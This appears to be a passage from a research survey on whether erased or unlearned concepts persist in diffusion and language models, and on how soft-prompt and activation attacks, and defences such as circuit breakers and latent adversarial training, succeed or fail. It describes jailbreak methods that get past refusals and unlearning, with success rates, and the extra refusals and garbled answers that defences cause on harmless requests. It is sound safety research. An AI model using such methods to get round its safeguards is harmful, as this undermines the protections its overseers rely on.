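*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes between methods that steer a model away from a concept and methods that make the model unlikely to draw it under any circumstances. Tests with learned embeddings suggest that many methods belong to the first group. Other audits have tested this without a learned embedding, but most also give the model information about the concept.

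In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) briefly fine-tuned models from which concepts had been erased, either on example images or by reversing the erasure training. For models erased with ESD, average recognition of ten objects rose from 0.5 percent to 47.0 percent with example images and to 76.7 percent with reversed training, slightly above the original model's 74.9 percent. For models erased with Unified Concept Editing, it rose from 11.2 percent to 58.3 and 48.8 percent, respectively.

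The first procedure, DreamBooth, is designed to teach models new subjects, so its success doesn't show that the model had retained the erased ones. The second is more informative because it uses no example images. The paper describes it as exploiting signals within the erased model. If the training targets came only from that model, it must still have contained information about the restored objects.

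In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) looked for a starting noise from which an erased model would redraw a given picture of the erased concept, without changing the model's weights or the prompt. Across nine erasure methods and six concepts, they found noises that reproduced the pictures closely and were roughly as probable as those for ordinary pictures. But a starting noise in this model has 16,384 numbers, over 20 times as many as an embedding, so it could carry much of the picture itself. A model that had never seen a church might also redraw one from the right noise.

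In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed the activations instead. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that responded less strongly to a concept after erasure. They then computed fixed directions from the original model's values for those features and added them to the erased model's activations. They tested this on scenes they had not used to compute the directions.

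The tests covered 67 combinations of concept and erasure method. In the better of two versions of the test, the erased concept reappeared in an average of 40 percent of pictures, compared with 2 percent for random directions. At least one version recovered the concept in 26 of 28 cases involving objects or nudity, but in only 14 of 39 involving styles or copyrighted characters and logos.

Directions computed for a different concept succeeded only 4 percent of the time. This is the closest these studies come to testing cross-concept transfer, and it shows that the directions are highly specific to their concept. However, the directions themselves encode the concept, and could produce it even when the prompt didn't mention it.

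These results were also exploratory, and the effect was weaker in new tests. For cats erased with Unified Concept Editing, the success rate was 76 percent at first but only about 15 percent (7 out of 48) in a new test, where random directions had no successes. Some apparent successes were only textures, such as cat fur without a cat. Shi and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear how much information about a concept survives erasure.

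### Carrying a concept or removing a refusal

In the experiments with objects and styles, the learned vector replaces the concept's name in the prompt. If the prompt asks for the vector in a snowy field, a church can appear only if the vector evokes churches, so the task makes the vector specific to that concept. But a jailbreak query still names its subject, such as fraud. The soft prompt only has to stop the refusal, so the same vectors might also work for a query about malware.

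In one result from Pham and colleagues, a vector added a concept as well as unblocking it. They placed a nudity vector in front of existing prompts, much like a learned prefix, and a detector's average count of exposed body parts rose from 26 in the erased models to 171. If the vector had only undone the erasure, the count should have returned to roughly the original model's 100.

New prompts also test different things in image models and language models. Images of a church in the snow and a church by the sea need much the same visual features, which one vector can evoke in both. A new question about Harry Potter may need a fact that the soft prompt does not encode, so a correct answer is better evidence that the knowledge is still in the weights.

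In language models, the closest parallel to an erased image concept is unlearned knowledge. A model that has unlearned Harry Potter gives wrong names for his friends, much as an image model with the concept of a church erased draws something else. A soft prompt could restore the correct answers by directing the model towards the novels, which would make the prompt concept-specific, or by undoing a general tendency to give wrong answers. The success on held-out Harry Potter questions fits both explanations, because the questions still identified the subject.

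To copy the image experiments more closely, researchers could replace the name "Harry Potter" in each question with a vector learned from passages of the novels, then ask for facts that those passages don't contain. If the model had unlearned two fictional worlds, they could also add the vector for one world to questions about the other, leaving the names in place. Correct answers about the second world would suggest that the vector undoes the unlearning in general.

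Some unlearning methods resemble concept erasure less closely. RMU disturbs a model's activations on hazardous biology, and a prefix that stops this doesn't need to carry any biology. Bypassing RMU may therefore be closer to removing a refusal than to recovering an erased concept such as a church.

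## Tests on other models and on models trained to resist

Researchers can learn what a soft prompt depends on by testing it on another model or by training the same model to resist it. Separately trained language models, unlike the erased image models, don't share a text encoder, and a soft prompt that jailbreaks one mostly fails on the others.

### Same words, different vectors

Two models can give the same answers to the same text but represent it in different coordinates. Suppose model A represents a request as the vector (2, 1) and refuses whenever the first number is positive. Model B stores the same numbers in the opposite order, as (1, 2), and refuses whenever the second is positive. They refuse the same requests, so any rewording that gets past one also gets past the other. But adding the vector (−3, 0) changes A's representation to (−1, 1), so A answers the request, and changes B's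 to (−2, 2), so B still refuses.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove a general version of this. One network computes $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its representation of the input and $w$ converts that into an output. A second network uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix. The two outputs are identical for every input, so an attack on the input transfers perfectly. If an attacker instead adds a vector $\delta$ to the representation, the outputs change by different amounts:

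$$w\cdot\delta \quad\text{in the first network,}\qquad w\cdot(Q\delta)\quad\text{in the second.}$$

If $Q$ is a random rotation and $\delta$ is the strongest attack of its size on the first network, the share of the effect that transfers to the second network is zero on average, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{H}$ for $H$ dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 1.6 percent, and the effect is equally likely to go in the wrong direction or the right one.

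Training starts from random numbers, and nothing in it pushes two models toward using the same coordinates. But Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation. Their proof also covers only a single linear step, while a soft prompt passes through many layers.

### Soft prompts on eight language models

Gupta and colleagues then tried this with eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They grouped the models by embedding length, because a soft prompt made for one model only fits another if their embeddings are equally long. For each model, they optimised five universal soft prompts of 80 vectors each on harmful requests from AdvBench. They then tested each soft prompt by placing it before held-out requests. GPT-4.1-mini rated how much each answer helped with the harmful request on a scale from 1 to 5.

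The soft prompts had almost no effect on other models, even when they worked well on the model they were trained on. The paper gives these results only as plots and describes its soft prompt attacks as unstable, since success on the original model varied greatly between runs. A soft prompt that fails on its original model can't test transfer, so only some of the 40 runs are informative.

Some of the learned prefixes from the successful runs also worked on held-out requests. The earlier evidence didn't show this for prefixes, because Schwinn and colleagues placed their universal soft prompts after the query. However, AdvBench mixes many subjects and contains many near-copies, so these results don't test whether a prefix is specific to one concept.

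Text attacks transferred better than soft prompts. Gupta and colleagues optimised text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, and tested the suffixes on 14 other models without a picture. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The comparison with soft prompts isn't direct, because each suffix had two source models and some of the target models contained a language model from the same family as those in the source models.

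In a better-controlled experiment, researchers trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Patterns added to the pictures fooled the other classifiers about as often as the ones they were made to attack, or slightly less often. Patterns added to the activations mostly failed on the other classifiers, although those added in the first layer sometimes worked. So even models with the same design and training data can differ enough internally to stop an attack on one from working on another.

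### When attacks on representations do transfer

Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 related models. Many soft prompts worked as well on another of these models as on the one they were trained on.

To find out why, the researchers ran 100 pieces of web text through pairs of models and compared the activations. The average cosine similarity was above 0.9 for related models and below 0.05 for independently developed ones. A second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares which texts each model places close together and ignores the choice of coordinates. Some independent models also scored high on CKA, up to 0.99. Such pairs would resemble models A and B, with the same arrangement in different coordinates. But the paper's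 formula leaves out the usual centring step, which can inflate the scores.

Earlier researchers had found that pictures optimised to jailbreak one vision-language model failed on others. In these models, a component called a projector converts the picture into vectors for the language model. Gupta and colleagues optimised those vectors directly and the attacks transferred, so they attribute the earlier failures to the projector. It is less clear why optimised vectors transferred here but not between the eight models above. The language models here may have been more closely related.

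These results don't show that soft prompts are concept-specific. A soft prompt that suppresses a refusal mechanism shared by all concepts should fail on an unrelated model, and so should one tied to fraud, because the other model uses different coordinates for both the mechanism and the concept.

A better test would use two copies of the same model, one made to unlearn Harry Potter and the other Middle-earth. A researcher could take a soft prompt trained on the first copy and add it to questions about Middle-earth in the second. Correct answers would suggest that the soft prompt undoes unlearning in general. Wrong answers would be informative only if soft prompts for Middle-earth worked in both copies.

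### Translating learned embeddings

If models differed only in their coordinates, a researcher could translate a learned vector from one to another. Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models* with 40 visual concepts and three models: one that generates pictures, one that finds objects in them, and one that classifies them. For each concept and model, they learned ten embeddings from eight example images, starting each from a different word, for a total of 1,200 embeddings.

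The researchers translated the embeddings with a linear map $T$, which they fitted to more than 40,000 words that both models have in their vocabularies:

$$\min_T\;\mathbb{E}_w\,\|x_w - T\,y_w\|^2 .$$

Here $y_w$ is the word's embedding in the first model and $x_w$ its embedding in the second. The figures below compare translated embeddings with ones learned directly for the new task. They are percentages of the direct embeddings' performance, on whichever of four datasets gave the best result:

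| Learned for | Tested on generation | Tested on detection | Tested on classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | | 28 | 59 |
| Detection | 30 | | 26 |
| Classification | 84 | 28 | |

The 84 percent figure is for common kinds of object. With more distinctive subjects, such as a particular toy, translation from classification to generation lost the fine details.

A poor map could explain these losses, so Trabucco and colleagues added a control to the published version, *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models* (2025). They translated the embeddings of ordinary words that they had not used to fit the map. The translated embeddings worked nearly as well as the second model's own embeddings for the same words. The map therefore translates ordinary words well but loses much of what optimisation adds.

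The change it adds can be very small. In a larger experiment with 4,800 embeddings, the researchers limited how far each one could move from its starting word. Performance stopped improving once an embedding could move half the distance to the nearest other word. An embedding that was still closest to "cat" could make the image model draw a vase, and unrelated starting words worked as well as related ones. A small error in the map could easily erase such a change.

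The change also took effect late in the text encoder. When Trabucco and colleagues used only the encoder's early layers, an embedding that started at "strawberry" and was trained to represent a sombrero produced strawberries. They compare these embeddings to adversarial perturbations, small changes that exploit the details of one model. A learned vector can therefore be specific to one concept inside a model without describing that concept in a way another model could use.

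### Circuit breakers

Defences change the model under attack while leaving much of it in place. Circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, are meant to stop a model from completing harmful answers. Let $a_{\text{old}}$ be the original model's activations on a harmful text and $a_{\text{new}}$ those of the model in training. The first part of the loss is

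$$\max\big(0,\;\cos(a_{\text{new}},a_{\text{old}})\big),$$

which is zero once the new activations are at right angles to the old ones. The second part keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. For models that already refuse well, the researchers trained on harmful answers without the requests. A soft prompt that only suppresses refusal should therefore fail, because the start of a harmful answer would still disrupt the activations.

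At first the defence seemed to work against learned embeddings, whose success rate fell from 92.1 to 15.7 percent on a Mistral model and from 80.4 to 9.6 percent on a Llama 3 model. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) then attacked the same two defended models in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* and succeeded on 100 percent of requests.

This is a cumulative success rate over 20 answers per request, but repeated attempts alone probably don't explain it. Without any attack, the defended models complied with 4.9 and 1.2 percent of requests. Twenty independent attempts at those rates would bring the cumulative rates to at most about 63 and 21 percent. The attack also reached 100 percent on three models without circuit breakers, so the result can't show whether the defence makes an attack harder.

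Schwinn and Geisler seem to have optimised a separate soft prompt for each request, so their work does not test transfer across queries. Schwinn and colleagues did test it, using universal soft prompts that got past circuit breakers on nearly all held-out requests by a cumulative measure, though the training and held-out sets both covered a mix of subjects.

Zou and colleagues tested how well their defence, rather than an attack, transfers between subjects. They trained a separate circuit breaker on each of six categories of harm and measured the success of six attacks in every category. Protection was strongest in the category used for training. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, also protected the other categories better than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime. This suggests that the activations behind harmful answers differ between subjects, even if the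 decision to refuse is largely shared. The narrow categories may also have had less varied training examples.

### Training on continuous attacks

Adversarial training searches for successful attacks during training and teaches the model to refuse despite them. This is slow with text attacks because each one requires a long search over tokens. Continuous adversarial training instead changes the embeddings of the request, and gradient methods can find such changes quickly (*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, 2026). In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) combine this with training on ordinary data to keep the model useful. They report that the resulting resistance can extend to text attacks.

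Latent adversarial training changes the activations in later layers. In the version by Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, each training request $x_i$ has a refusal $y_i$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y_i$. Let $f$ be the layers before the change, $g$ the layers after it, and $\theta$ the model's weights. Training alternates between two steps:

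$$\min_{\delta_i}\,\mathcal L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\tilde y_i\big),\qquad \min_\theta\sum_i\mathcal L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),y_i\big).$$

The first step finds a limited change $\delta_i$ that makes the harmful answer more likely. The second adjusts the weights so that the model refuses anyway.

Sheshadri and colleagues combined this with training on embedding attacks. On a Llama 3 model, the attack success rate fell from 19.7 to 0.9 percent for text suffixes and from 48.8 to 6.8 percent for attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer. The combined training took about nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training, while a method that trains on text suffixes took over 6,500 times as much. None of the six attacks they tested used a soft prompt, either universal or per-query.

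Each request has its own $\delta_i$, so training uses per-query attacks. In principle this should also protect against universal ones. Write $\mathcal L_i(P)$ for the attacker's loss on query $i$ with soft prompt $P$. Then

$$\min_P\frac1N\sum_i\mathcal L_i(P)\;\ge\;\frac1N\sum_i\min_{P_i}\mathcal L_i(P_i).$$

A universal soft prompt can't achieve a lower average loss than the best separate prompts for each query, because the separate prompts could all be copies of it. So a model that keeps the loss high against every per-query soft prompt also keeps it high against every universal one.

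However, the training gives no such guarantee, because it covers limited changes at existing positions, while a soft prompt adds new positions with unrestricted vectors. A lower loss also doesn't always mean more success. On the Harry Potter questions, universal soft prompts did better than per-query ones. Only a direct test on held-out queries would show how well this defence works.

### The cost for harmless requests

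A model that refused everything would resist every soft prompt, so tests of a defence should also include harmless requests. After latent adversarial training, compliance with harmless requests fell from 97.6 to 96.2 percent on Llama 2 and from 100 to 99.8 percent on Llama 3. With circuit breakers, the refusal rate on ordinary conversations rose from 2.0 to 3.4 percent on Mistral and from 2.2 to 6.2 percent on Llama 3.

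Defences can make a model garble its answers to harmless requests, which refusal counts can miss. Wertheizer and colleagues tested defended models on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. With circuit breakers, Llama 3 gave garbled answers 77 percent of the time and Mistral 22.1 percent. Of two newer defences, CRL raised Mistral's refusals of harmless requests by 17.6 percentage points and garbled 33.6 percent of its answers, while RepBend raised refusals by 9.2 points. These requests are harder than ordinary conversation, and the researchers were comparing the defences with their own method, AnchorRep.

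Garbling also makes the attack results harder to interpret, because a low success rate may only mean that the model no longer writes coherently about anything resembling a harmful subject.

### Old soft prompts and new ones

Reusing a soft prompt from the undefended model is the quickest way to test a defence, but it can miss a remaining vulnerability. Suppose a defence only swapped the two coordinates of model A, turning it into model B. The old vector (−3, 0) would stop working, but the new vector (0, −3) would work just as well as the old one had, so model B would be exactly as vulnerable as model A.

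If an old soft prompt fails, the attacker's loss is high for that one set of vectors. Security depends on the lowest loss that *any* soft prompt can reach on the defended model, so the researcher has to optimise a new one after the defence is in place. With AnchorRep, text attacks from other models succeeded at most 1.1 percent of the time, but new embedding attacks succeeded 40 to 88 percent of the time on the two largest models. Ben-Tov and colleagues' attention-based mitigation weakened existing text suffixes, but that result doesn't show how well it would work against new ones.

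Failure to find a new soft prompt is stronger evidence, but the optimiser may have missed one that works, as it evidently did in the first tests of circuit breakers.

Old soft prompts can still help to explain how an attack works. If a researcher changes one small component of the model and an old soft prompt then fails on fraud but not on malware, the prompt probably needed that component for fraud, even if a newly optimised soft prompt could get around the change.

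### Services that accept only text

Users can't directly apply any of these soft prompts to a service that accepts only text, because they can't enter the vectors, even if the service's model is a fine-tuned relative of an open model for which someone already has a working soft prompt. Schwinn and Geisler therefore consider embedding attacks unrealistically strong for testing proprietary models and relevant mainly to open ones.

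Replacing each vector with its nearest word is unlikely to get around this. In the experiments by Trabucco and colleagues, the word nearest to an embedding that produced a vase could be "cat", and typing "cat" produces a cat. Text suffixes already consist of tokens and can be typed in, so a service that is safe from soft prompts may still be open to other jailbreaks. A service that accepts pictures gives users some influence over the vectors that reach the language model, but users can only supply vectors that its vision components can produce.
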